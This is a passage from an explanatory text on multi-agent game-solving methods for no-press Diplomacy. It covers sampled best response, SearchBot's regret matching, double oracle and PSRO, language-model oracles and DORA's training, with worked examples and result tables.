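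Anthony and colleagues also tested these ideas on Colonel Blotto, a game small enough for exact calculation. Each player secretly divides some coins among several fields and tries to have the most coins on as many fields as possible. With ten coins and three fields, every fixed division loses to some other one. For example, 4-3-3 loses to 5-4-1. IBR with exact best responses made no progress, and an opponent could fully exploit it at every step. With sampled best responses, it came about as close to equilibrium as some versions of fictitious play. In four two-player versions of the game, fictitious play reached a set accuracy roughly 1,200 to 2,800 times faster with sampled responses than with exact ones, although the exact method was more accurate in the long run.

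### Match results of best response policy iteration

The table gives the average score of one agent against six others. Survivors of an unfinished game split the score equally. The results for each of the three new variants combine five training runs.

| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six IBR | Six FPPI-1 | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 12.9% | 20.3% | 10.9% |
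| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 13.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% |

All three variants beat DipNet, both when one copy plays six DipNets and when six copies play one DipNet. FPPI-2 is the strongest and FPPI-1 the weakest when the variants play each other, but the order is reversed when each plays six DipNets.

A further experiment suggests why. Anthony and colleagues trained versions that took their candidate actions from different networks, and tested each against six DipNets and against six agents drawn from all their training runs. These are the averages over several variants:

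| Source of candidate actions | Against six DipNets | Against six agents trained by best response policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| The original imitation network | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| The latest network | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Half from each | 21.4% | 15.5% |

Agents that took candidates only from their latest network scored slightly less than an equal share among DipNets. But a lone DipNet scored only 1.6% against six of them, so they were not weak in general. Anthony and colleagues suggest that candidates from the imitation network keep an agent's style close enough to DipNet's for it to do well among DipNets. Such an agent probably still shares some of the conventions that DipNet learned from people.

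The comparison with DipNet somewhat favors the new method, because training began with best responses to a network that imitates the same human games. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper by Anthony and colleagues, questioned the fairness of this comparison, and the team's reply only partly resolved their concerns. The team also ran matches between networks saved at different points in a training run, which don't have this problem, and nearly every network beat all the earlier ones. This was true even of IBR, which trains each network only against the one before it.

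The new agents also cooperated differently from the imitators, supporting other players' attacks more often and their defenses less often. Powers within reach of each other were at peace less often than in the imitators' games, but peace on one turn predicted peace on the next about as well. Actor-critic training, by contrast, had weakened that link.

### How exploitable the trained agents were

Sampled best response can also measure how exploitable a finished agent is by searching for replies to it. Anthony and colleagues gave a lone exploiter access to the agent's policy and value networks and had it play six copies of the agent. The strongest exploiters scored 48%, more than three times an equal one-seventh share, and training the agent did little to reduce that score.

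Training did help against a less informed exploiter. This exploiter took its candidates from the human imitation network and its value network from a separate training run, and it had only a few samples of the agent's likely actions. Anthony and colleagues consider this test relevant to play against people, who learned to exploit earlier bots within a few games. With four samples per turn, the exploiter scored about 13 percentage points above an equal share against IBR, 14 against FPPI-2 and 26 against FPPI-1.

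Sampled best response was harder to exploit than the networks that learned to copy it. With four samples per turn, the best exploiter gained 34 points against the final IBR network, but only 19 when sampled best response played in that network's place. Sampling errors made the agent's play less predictable, as in the coin-tossing example, whereas an exact best response would have been a fixed choice and easy to exploit.

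### How SearchBot chooses an action

Sampled best response treats the opponents' strategies as fixed. If France can take an undefended German center, the procedure recommends the attack even when Germany should expect it. SearchBot instead looks for a set of strategies in which all seven players respond well to each other.

To do this, it treats the current turn as a small game of its own, called a *stage game*, with a few actions per player and estimated final scores as payoffs. It solves a new stage game on every turn:

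1. The imitation network lists the most likely actions for each player, usually five times as many as the player has units. A player with three units gets 15 candidate actions, and a player with ten units gets 50.
2. Regret matching computes a mixture of the candidate actions for every player.
3. To value a combination of actions, SearchBot works out the resulting position and plays on from there for two or three movement turns, with the imitation network choosing everyone's orders. This short continuation is a *rollout*. A value network then estimates the final scores.
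4. SearchBot draws its own action from the mixture computed for its power.

Gray and colleagues found no benefit in rollouts longer than three or four movement turns. Even with only two candidate actions to choose from, SearchBot did far better against DipNet than its imitation network did alone.

That network, which Gray and colleagues call the *blueprint*, improves on DipNet's design. They trained it on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy, using only the actions of players with above-average ratings. Paquette and colleagues had selected players who finished a game with at least seven centers. That selection is reasonable for an agent that only copies, but an agent that searches also has to predict what losing players will do. Without search, the blueprint scored 20.2% against six DipNets.

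### Regret matching

An action's *regret* is the total amount a player would have gained so far by always choosing that action instead of following the mixtures actually used. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. On iteration *t*, the probability of action *a* is

πᵗ(*a*) = max(0, *R*ᵗ(*a*)) / Σ max(0, *R*ᵗ(*a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the player's candidate actions *a*′. If no action has positive regret, as at the start, all actions get the same probability.

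Each player then samples one action from their mixture. Let *b* be the actions sampled for the other players, and *v*(*a*, *b*) the player's payoff for answering them with *a*. The new regret is

*R*ᵗ⁺¹(*a*) = *R*ᵗ(*a*) + *v*(*a*, *b*) − Σ πᵗ(*a*′) *v*(*a*′, *b*).

The last term is the average payoff of the player's current mixture against *b*, so an action's regret rises if the action would have done better than the mixture and falls if it would have done worse.

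In the small game, both players start with probabilities of one half. Suppose the first sample has the attacker striking west and the defender covering east. Against that defense, striking west scores 2 and striking east scores −3, so the attacker's mixture averages −0.5. The attacker's regret becomes 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5 for striking west and −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5 for striking east. Only the regret for striking west is positive, so the attacker strikes west with certainty on the next iteration. The defender's regrets are updated in the same way, to 1.5 for covering west and −1.5 for covering east.

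| Iteration | Chance of striking west | Chance of covering west | Sampled actions | Attacker's new regrets (west, east) | Defender's new regrets (west, east) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Strike west, cover east | 2.5, −2.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | Strike west, cover west | 2.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −4.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | Strike west, cover west | 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −7.5 |

On the second and third iterations, the attacker runs into the defender and loses a point each time, so the regret for striking east grows by 2. On the fourth, the attacker strikes west with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5), or 62.5%. The mixtures keep changing after that, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium, which here is the same 4/7 and 5/7 as before.

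Sampling makes the calculation feasible. If seven players have 50 candidate actions each, the stage game has about 8 × 10¹¹ combinations of actions. One iteration of sampled regret matching computes payoffs for only 350 of them, because it tests each player's 50 actions against one sampled action from each of the other players. SearchBot ran between 256 and 4,096 iterations, which took 2 to 20 minutes per turn on one graphics processor.

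SearchBot also departs from the textbook procedure by picking its action from the last iteration's mixture instead of the average mixture. The last mixture often puts nearly all its weight on one action, which would be easy to exploit if opponents could predict it, but it depends on random samples that they can't see. Gray and colleagues tested this on the first two turns of the game by averaging the last mixtures of 1,024 separate runs. The result was less exploitable than the average mixture from a single run.

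### Regret matching with seven players

With seven players, regret matching, like fictitious play, guarantees only that play over all iterations approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But in practice, Gray and colleagues found that the amount each player could gain by switching to another candidate action shrank toward zero over the iterations, so the mixtures came close to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

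They also checked whether two separate runs might reach incompatible equilibria, as in the majority-voting game. Averaging the mixtures from two runs gave strategies about as close to equilibrium as those from one run, so the runs were compatible. However, both runs used the same candidate actions and value estimates, so the test can't show whether SearchBot's equilibrium is compatible with how people play.

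Small differences in estimated value can make SearchBot play very differently from humans. In one run on the opening turn, the blueprint gave a 62% probability to a Turkish opening that moves the army in Smyrna to Constantinople. After 512 iterations, SearchBot gave it 3%. It favored an opening that moves that army to Armenia, on the Russian border, which the blueprint gave only 25%. The estimated final scores were 12.8% for the Constantinople opening and 13.8% for the Armenia opening.

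### SearchBot against other agents

Gray and colleagues compared SearchBot with BRBot, an agent that uses the same candidate actions and rollouts but plays a best response to the blueprint, assuming that the other six players will act as the imitation network predicts. The table gives sum-of-squares scores in one-against-six tests.

| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six blueprints | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
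|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 11.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Blueprint | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot scores higher than SearchBot against imitators because its assumption about how they play is right or nearly right. SearchBot prepares for opponents who also choose their moves well, which lowers its score against imitators but helps it against those stronger opponents. It scores more than an equal share among BRBots, while BRBot scores less than an equal share among SearchBots. SearchBot also averaged 69.3% in 25 games against six copies of Albert, the best of the hand-written bots.

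BRBot's success is surprising given the result of a similar experiment by Anthony and colleagues. They applied sampled best response during play to networks trained only on human games, and the agent scored just 12.5% against six DipNets. They suspect that a value network trained on human games is inaccurate on the positions that arise when networks play each other. BRBot depends less on its value network because its rollouts play out the next few turns before using it. This may explain much of the gap, though the two teams also used different networks and scoring rules.

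In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues rank the agents trained by best response policy iteration above pure imitators and below agents that search during play. The ranking does not account for the time needed to choose a move. Anthony and colleagues' trained networks can choose an action almost at once, while SearchBot takes minutes. Later developers mostly accepted the longer wait and also used equilibrium search to produce training games. According to *DipLLM*, the later agent Cicero needed up to 448 graphics processors to produce such games.

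### SearchBot against people

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), almost twice an equal share. Each game's host chose the scoring rule, and most hosts chose to split draws equally among the survivors. Under the sum-of-squares rule, SearchBot would have averaged 30.9%. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site's Ghost-Rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

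This is strong evidence that SearchBot could play well among people, although the agent changed over the three months of games as the team fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network. Results also varied by country, from 38.0% as England to 14.6% as Turkey, but with fewer than 20 games per country, these differences may be largely due to chance.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. The best was a win as England, which Goff called the best gunboat game in ages. In another game, SearchBot played Russia and appeared to successfully signal an alliance to Turkey through its moves. Goff gave the lowest score to a game in which SearchBot, playing France, kept attacking Germany when it should have helped stop another player who was close to winning. He held SearchBot partly responsible for the loss.

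Gray and colleagues noticed the same fault in other endgames. One possible cause is that their network's input is only the current position and the most recent orders, so it may predict poorly how a potential ally will react to being attacked. SearchBot also chooses only the current turn's action and assumes that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, so it cannot plan a longer period of cooperation.

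### How exploitable SearchBot was

Training an exploiter takes a huge number of games, and SearchBot was too slow to play them. So Gray and colleagues trained a network to copy SearchBot and trained exploiters against six of these copies. The exploiters reached at least 42%, compared with at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint. The copy was weaker than SearchBot, so the original is probably harder to exploit, but the test doesn't show by how much.

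Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, the two experts who averaged 39.1% against six DipNets, also looked for weaknesses in the blueprint and SearchBot. They had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They played five games as each country against each bot, and their average fell to 22.5% against six blueprints and 5.7% against six SearchBots. Against SearchBot, they averaged 40% in the five games as France and scored nothing in the other 30.

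Two experts did not find a reliable way to exploit SearchBot in 35 games. This is a narrower claim than the conclusion of Gray and colleagues, that expert humans cannot exploit it. Six identical players can be hard for an outsider to beat even if they play badly. But the experts had no such trouble with DipNet, so search had removed weaknesses that people could find quickly.

### Good actions missing from the list

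Both methods can choose only among the candidate actions that their networks propose, and those networks learned from human games. Best response policy iteration can make a rare action more common over time, but only after the action has appeared among the candidates and been judged the best of them. If the network gives an action a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is about one in 60,000. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* notes that such an action may never be reinforced as it should be. SearchBot is stricter because it considers only the highest-ranked actions, and more iterations of regret matching cannot help if the right action is not among them.

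The problem is worst late in the game, when players have many units and the network has seen few similar positions. A player with 17 units has roughly 10²⁴ possible actions, of which SearchBot considers 85. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some endgames none of SearchBot's candidate actions could have prevented a loss.

SearchBot may also have missed a win as Austria, in one of the games Goff reviewed, because the right action was not among its candidates. England left St Petersburg badly defended for four turns in a row, and capturing it would have given Austria its 18th center. The attack required four coordinated orders. The army in Moscow had to move to St Petersburg with support from Livonia, while Prussia and Warsaw supported Livonia against an English attack. SearchBot never played this combination, though Goff thought any decent human player would have. To find actions its network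 does not propose, an agent has to search more widely, as the double-oracle method does.

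## The double-oracle method on small and large games

The double-oracle method solves a game restricted to a short list of actions for each player, then searches the full game for actions that would do better and adds them to the lists. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that has to cross a building while avoiding hidden sensors.

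The robot has a map, but it doesn't know where its adversary has placed the sensors and can't detect them on the way. If it always takes the same route, the adversary will watch that route, so the robot has to choose at random among several. The adversary also has to randomise its sensor positions, or the robot will avoid them. This is a two-player zero-sum game like the one with the western and eastern centers, but with far too many routes to list. The adversary also has many options, since there are 4,950 ways to place two sensors among 100 possible locations.

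Calculating both mixtures at once is slow, but calculating one player's best response is much easier. If the adversary's mixture is fixed, every cell of the map has an average penalty, which depends on how likely a sensor is to see it, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total penalty. A procedure that returns a best response is called an *oracle*, and the method is "double" because it uses one for each player.

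### The steps of the method

1. Give each player a list with one action on it.
2. Find an equilibrium of the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only the actions on their lists.
3. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture among all the actions of the full game.
4. If both best responses are already on the lists, stop. Otherwise, add the new ones and go back to step 2.

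Let σ(*b*) be the probability that the opponent plays action *b*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) the player's payoff for answering it with *a*. Step 3 then looks for

*a*′ = argmax Σ σ(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*),

which is the action *a* with the highest expected payoff. The search covers every action *a* in the full game, but the sum covers only the actions *b* on the opponent's list. Suppose each player has a million actions and the lists have ten. A search that simply tries every action needs ten million payoffs per player, whereas the full table of the game has a trillion entries.

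### A worked example

Suppose we add three useless moves, twig, leaf and feather, to rock-paper-scissors. They all lose to rock, paper and scissors, and draw with each other. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Both players start with only twig on their lists.

| Round | Each player's list | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
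| 1 | Twig | Twig | Rock, paper or scissors | 1 |
| 2 | Twig, rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 3 | Twig, rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 4 | Twig, rock, paper, scissors | Rock, paper and scissors, 1/3 each | Rock, paper or scissors | 0 |

In the first round, both players can only play twig, so they draw. Rock, paper and scissors all beat twig, so the oracle has to choose among three equally good responses. If it picks the first, both players add rock.

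Rock beats twig, so in the second round's equilibrium both players always play rock. Against rock, paper scores 1, rock scores 0 and the other four moves score −1, so both players add paper to their lists. Paper beats everything else on the lists, so both players always play it in the third round, and the best response is scissors.

In the fourth round, the lists contain rock, paper, scissors and twig. The equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each and never play twig. Against this mixture, rock, paper and scissors each win, draw and lose equally often, for an average of 0, while twig, leaf and feather always lose. No move in the full game earns more than 0, so the method stops.

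The method never adds leaf or feather to the lists, so the last restricted game has 16 combinations of moves, compared with 36 in the full game. With a million useless moves instead of three, it would still need only four rounds.

### Why it ends at an equilibrium

The method eventually stops because the game has a finite number of actions and every round except the last adds at least one new action.

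When the double-oracle method stops, the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. If a player's expected payoff at the restricted equilibrium is *v*, then by the definition of an equilibrium, no action on the player's list earns more than *v* against the opponent's mixture. If the player's best response in the full game is on that list, then no action in the full game earns more than *v* either. The same argument applies to the opponent, so neither player gains by switching.

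In a two-player zero-sum game, the best responses also show how close an unfinished run is to the answer. If the first player's best response earns 1 against the second player's mixture, the second player can hold the first to 1 by playing that mixture, so the value of the full game is at most 1. The second player's best response gives a lower limit in the same way. In the example, the limits are −1 and 1 for three rounds and then both become 0. McMahan and colleagues stop when the limits are closer together than a chosen tolerance. Games with infinitely many actions need a tolerance because the exact method may never finish, according to *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020).

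*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) says it is more common to use a looser test, which stops the method when the value of the restricted game hardly changes between rounds. This test can fail badly. In the example, both players always have the same list, so the restricted game has a value of 0 in every round. With the looser test, the method would stop in the second round and give always playing rock as the solution.

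The argument also assumes the oracle is exact. If it misses good actions, the method may stop because the search failed, and the result is an equilibrium only with respect to the actions the oracle can find.

### When the method saves work

The double-oracle method doesn't help with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because the game's equilibrium uses every move. In any game whose equilibria all mix most of the available actions, the method is slower than solving the full game directly, because it also solves a series of smaller games along the way.

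The method can be slow even when the equilibrium is simple. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a game in which two players each pick a number and the larger number wins. A win is worth 1 point, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number allowed. If both lists start with only 0, the best response is 1, because it wins by exactly one. The best response to 1 is then 2, and so on. With numbers of up to 20 binary digits, the method takes 1,048,575 steps to reach the equilibrium.

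Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to find strong strategies, even in games too large to enumerate. McMahan and colleagues compared the method with solving the robot's whole problem at once as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible sensor placements, the linear program took 56.8 seconds, while double oracle took 1.9 seconds over 15 rounds. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the linear program took 8,713 seconds and double oracle took 18.3 seconds, though the computer was short of memory when solving the linear program.

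The savings on the robot's problem come from using a shortest-path algorithm, which is much faster than a general solver, and from the fact that most routes and placements are not worth using. In one solution with 32 possible placements, the adversary used four of them 99% of the time. Diplomacy is probably similar in the second respect, since most of a player's 10²⁰ actions are plainly bad. But nobody has a shortcut for finding the best action, so DORA searches only a sample of them.

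### Adding whole policies

In a long game, a pure strategy specifies an action for every situation that could arise. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended double oracle to such games with *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). In PSRO, each item on a player's list is a policy, usually a trained neural network, and the oracle is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

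PSRO keeps a list of policies, starting with one that moves at random. In each round, it plays the listed policies against each other to estimate a table of average payoffs. A *meta-solver* uses the table to calculate how often each player should use each policy. A new network then trains over many games against opponents drawn from that mixture, and joins the list when its training ends.

The choice of meta-solver determines which method PSRO becomes. It is double oracle if the solver returns a Nash equilibrium, a form of fictitious play if the solver gives all past policies equal weight, and iterated best response if the solver puts all the weight on the newest policy. Researchers have used variants of PSRO in games as large as StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego.

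Lanctot and colleagues wanted to prevent agents from adapting too closely to the partners they trained with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a simple simulated world, then paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random seeds. On three maps, ordinary self-taught agents scored 34%, 63% and 72% less with these new partners than with their own training partners. Agents trained with a faster approximation of PSRO scored only 6%, 8% and 15% less. Practice against a mixture of policies made them much less dependent on one partner's habits, although every policy in the mixture still came from the same training run.

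The results in Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards, were less clear. PSRO and its approximation at first became less exploitable faster than a version of fictitious play, but then leveled off and ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO picks one policy at the start and follows it for the whole game, while fictitious play learns a separate mixture for each decision. PSRO did better than fictitious play against a set of fixed opponents, some of them weak.

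### Adding single actions within a turn

Bakhtin and colleagues' *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* applies double oracle to the stage game, so each item on the list is a single action, such as one set of French orders for Spring 1903. The payoffs are the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. The agent finds a best response without training, by comparing possible actions against the other players' current mixtures. With several opponents, the σ(*b*) in the formula becomes the product of their separate probabilities.

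Finding a new item therefore takes far less computation than in PSRO, where it may take millions of practice games, but the item is useful only in the current position, so the agent has to start a new list on the next turn. The method's lasting effect comes from training, in which the policy network learns to propose the actions that ended up in the equilibrium.

The results also depend more on the value network than they do in PSRO, which can evaluate a policy by playing games to the end. Within a single turn, double oracle uses the value network to find best responses, so if the network's estimate for a position is too high, the search will favor actions that lead there.

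This form of the method is well suited to the problem SearchBot had as Austria, when its candidate actions did not include the attack on St Petersburg, which needed four matching orders. All four orders belonged to Austria, so together they were one action. An exact oracle would have compared that action with all the others and added it if it had the highest expected score.

### Which strategies to add, and how much to use them

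Most PSRO methods choose what to add using only the payoffs between strategies already on the lists. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any meta-solver limited to these payoffs, there are games of any size in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a solver with access to the full game's payoffs could finish in a few rounds.

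In the third round of the worked example, such a solver could find a less exploitable strategy than the restricted equilibrium. With twig, rock and paper on the lists, that equilibrium is always to play paper, which loses 1 to scissors. A player with the same list could instead play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. Scissors would then win 2/3 of the time and lose 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3 instead of 1, and paper would also gain 1/3.

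Zhang and colleagues measure a list by its *population exploitability*, which is the exploitability of the best mixture it allows. In this case, it is 1/3. Their method trains several candidate policies against different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability that each would produce if added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. In their experiments, this method got closer to equilibrium than earlier PSRO methods with the same amount of play.

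Many versions of double oracle gradually shift weight toward strategies that have done well instead of solving each restricted game exactly, so they must set a weight for each new strategy. One of them, Online Double Oracle, resets all weights to be equal whenever a strategy joins, which discards what it has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have earned if it had been included from the start. This takes a single calculation, because a strategy's total payoff over past rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If two old strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned a weight of 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

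In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, this method found the strategies needed for an equilibrium after about 20 best responses, compared with about 55 for equal resets. But when Wang and colleagues made the oracle inexact, as it always is in large games, the method became more exploitable than equal resets in Leduc poker and in a small version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Giving less weight to the past solved this, although they chose the best discount for each game after seeing the results.

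Language models have also helped design meta-solvers. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve produced a complicated solver, and the researchers removed the parts that didn't help in new games. The simplified solver subtracts the average payoff of all listed policies from each policy's payoff and applies regret matching to the result. The researchers compared both solvers with standard ones on 18 games, including four used to develop them. Both ranked in the top three on every game and had the lowest exploitability on 12. Neither has a proof of convergence, and all the games were small enough for exact calculation.

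### Language models as oracles

Other recent work uses a language model as the oracle. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each new policy as a program. The model received the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents' current programs or a summary of it. In some versions, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. The method builds on LLM-PSRO, a 2025 system that uses a language model to generate several programs and keeps the best one.

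The method was tested in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. Random play draws on average, so a program can win on average only by detecting patterns in its opponent's throws. The best version of the method won by an average of 160 points and lost its worst match by 38. Standard PSRO with neural networks lost by an average of 109 points and lost its worst match by 423.

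Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included material on rock-paper-scissors strategies. Without information about its opponents, the model still won by an average of 135 points, but it lost its worst match by 614. Prior knowledge was apparently enough to beat weak programs, and the information about opponents made the strategies harder to exploit.

In repeated Leduc poker, the best version averaged 49 points against three opponents, compared with 40 for a near-equilibrium strategy and 13 for standard PSRO. People can read the programs and see why they work. One program estimated how often its opponent folded, so it bluffed constantly against an opponent who always folded. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games as complex as Stratego.

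Two other projects use the same loop outside ordinary games. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both policies and the environments that test them. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the loop to search for problem-solving rules.

### More than two players

The steps of double oracle work for any number of players, and Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2020) note in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that PSRO applies in principle to games with many players. If the method stops because no player has a better action anywhere in the full game, the result is still a Nash equilibrium.

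But each round becomes harder to compute as the number of players grows. With ten policies per player, the payoff table has 100 entries for two players and ten million for seven. With more than two players, finding an equilibrium from the table is also hard in general, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Any two-player game can become a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and receives whatever makes the total zero, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player games with arbitrary payoffs. Regret matching is a practical substitute, but it is no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium when there are more than two players.

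The equilibrium the method finds is also less useful outside two-player zero-sum games. In the majority-voting game, the odd one out loses a point. If all three lists start with only 0, no player gains by adding 1, so the method stops in the first round. If they start with only 1, it stops at 1. The starting list decides which of the two incompatible equilibria a player learns. In a two-player zero-sum game, the starting list affects only how long the method takes, because all equilibria are equally safe.

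Lanctot and colleagues warn that with more players, policies trained against an equilibrium will adapt too closely to that equilibrium. They address this by giving every policy on the list some minimum probability, so that new policies also train against less likely opponents. This makes training more varied, but it can't introduce a convention that no policy on the list follows. Li and colleagues' tests, which included poker with three and four players, have a similar limit because exploitability doesn't measure how well a strategy does with unfamiliar players.

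Double oracle can also miss opportunities that require two players to change their orders together. Suppose France could take Burgundy by attacking from Marseilles with English support from Picardy, but neither order is on the players' lists. Adding either order alone gains its player nothing, because the attack fails without support and the support has no effect without the attack. Each oracle holds the other players' mixtures fixed, so the method may stop without ever trying the two orders together. This can happen even with an exact oracle, which can find any combination of one player's own orders, however unlikely.

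## How DORA learns without human games

An exact oracle has to compare every action available to a player, which is impossible on most turns of Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues saw how missing an action can hurt play when an early version of their agent played France against a human Austria in the two-player game. A French army stood in Tyrolia, next to several of Austria's supply centers. None of the candidate actions the agent considered for Austria would both dislodge this army and cut off its escape, so the agent rated its position highly and predicted that the army would get away to Munich. It also ordered its unit in Marseilles to move to Piedmont.

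Austria had six units, with 17, 6, 8, 18, 18 and 16 legal orders, so it had 4,230,144 possible actions. Exactly two of them dislodge the army in Tyrolia and leave Piedmont as its only retreat. Human players quickly noticed this. Because the agent had moved its own unit into Piedmont, the army could not retreat and was removed from the board.

If an agent tests 1,000 of Austria's actions at random, its chance of finding at least one of the two good ones is

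1 − (1 − 2/4,230,144)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05%.

Many of the four million actions contain orders that don't fit together, such as support for a move that no unit makes. Bakhtin and colleagues count about 400,000 coordinated actions, and testing 1,000 of those at random would still succeed only 0.5% of the time.

A computer could compare all four million actions during a real game, but a seventh unit with 26 legal orders would raise the number to 110 million, which is too many. Finding the right action on this turn would also come too late for France, which should have avoided the position. The agent's networks have to learn during training that such positions are bad, and training leaves time to test only about 1,000 actions in each search.

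DORA, short for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration, is an agent whose training combines two procedures. *Deep Nash value iteration* trains a value network and a policy network on equilibria that the agent computes during self-play, and a double-oracle step searches for good actions that the policy network has not proposed.

### From Q-learning to Nash Q-learning

Deep Nash value iteration builds on Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for a single agent. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in position *s*. When the agent takes the action, receives reward *r* and reaches position *s*′, it updates the estimate:

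*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The maximum runs over all actions *a*′ available in the new position, because the method assumes the agent will choose the best one.

With several players, the best action depends on what the others do, so the maximum no longer makes sense. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) replaces it with each player's expected payoff at a Nash equilibrium. The method estimates *Q* for every combination of the players' actions, treats the next position as a stage game with those estimates as payoffs, and finds an equilibrium of that game.

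A table of *Q* values for Diplomacy would need an entry for every combination of actions in every position. Bakhtin and colleagues avoid this because the rules determine exactly which position follows from a combination of actions, and the reward depends only on the position reached. It is therefore enough to estimate the value of positions:

*V*(*s*) ← (1 − α) *V*(*s*) + α [*r*(*s*) + γ Σ σ(*a*) *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))].

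Here *a* is a combination of actions, one per player, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position it leads to. *V*(*s*) lists each player's expected score, and *r*(*s*) is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. σ(*a*) is the probability of *a* at the equilibrium of the stage game. Since players choose independently, it is the product of their separate probabilities. The sum runs over all combinations.

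An example with invented numbers shows one update. France can attack a western or an eastern center, and Austria can cover only one of them. The value network estimates France's final score after each combination of moves, and Austria's score is 1 minus France's.

| | Austria covers west | Austria covers east |
|---|---|---|
| **France strikes west** | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **France strikes east** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

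This is the guessing game from the first section on a different scale, so the equilibrium is the same. France strikes west with probability 4/7 and Austria covers west with probability 5/7, which gives France an expected score of 0.486. If the old estimate for the position was 0.60 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.486, or about 0.589. Repeated updates would bring it to 0.486 if the four estimates in the table stayed the same.

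DORA updates its estimate of each position's value from the positions that follow it. These estimates become reliable first at the end of the game, where the score is certain, and then one turn earlier at a time, back toward the opening.

### The two networks and their losses

Diplomacy has far too many positions for a table of values, so DORA uses a value network, which can also estimate positions it has never seen. It also uses a policy network to pick the candidate actions, because the stage game over all legal actions is too large to solve. On each turn of a self-play game, DORA goes through these steps:

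1. Sample 250 actions for each player from the policy network, and keep the 50 to which the network gives the highest probability.
2. Use the double-oracle step to look for better actions and add them to the lists.
3. Solve the stage game over the listed actions with 256 iterations of regret matching, the procedure that SearchBot uses.
4. Store the position, each player's equilibrium mixture and each player's expected score.
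5. Draw an action for every player, usually from the equilibrium mixture, and move on to the next position.

DORA improves on basic regret matching in two ways. It gives iteration *t* a weight of *t*, so the early iterations, when the mixtures are still poor, matter little, and the second half of the 256 iterations carries about 75% of the total weight. It also counts the most recent iteration twice when it computes regrets.

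Separate processes draw random batches of stored positions and adjust the networks to reduce two *losses*, which measure how far the networks' outputs are from their targets. Write *w* for the adjustable settings of the value network and *u* for those of the policy network. The value loss is

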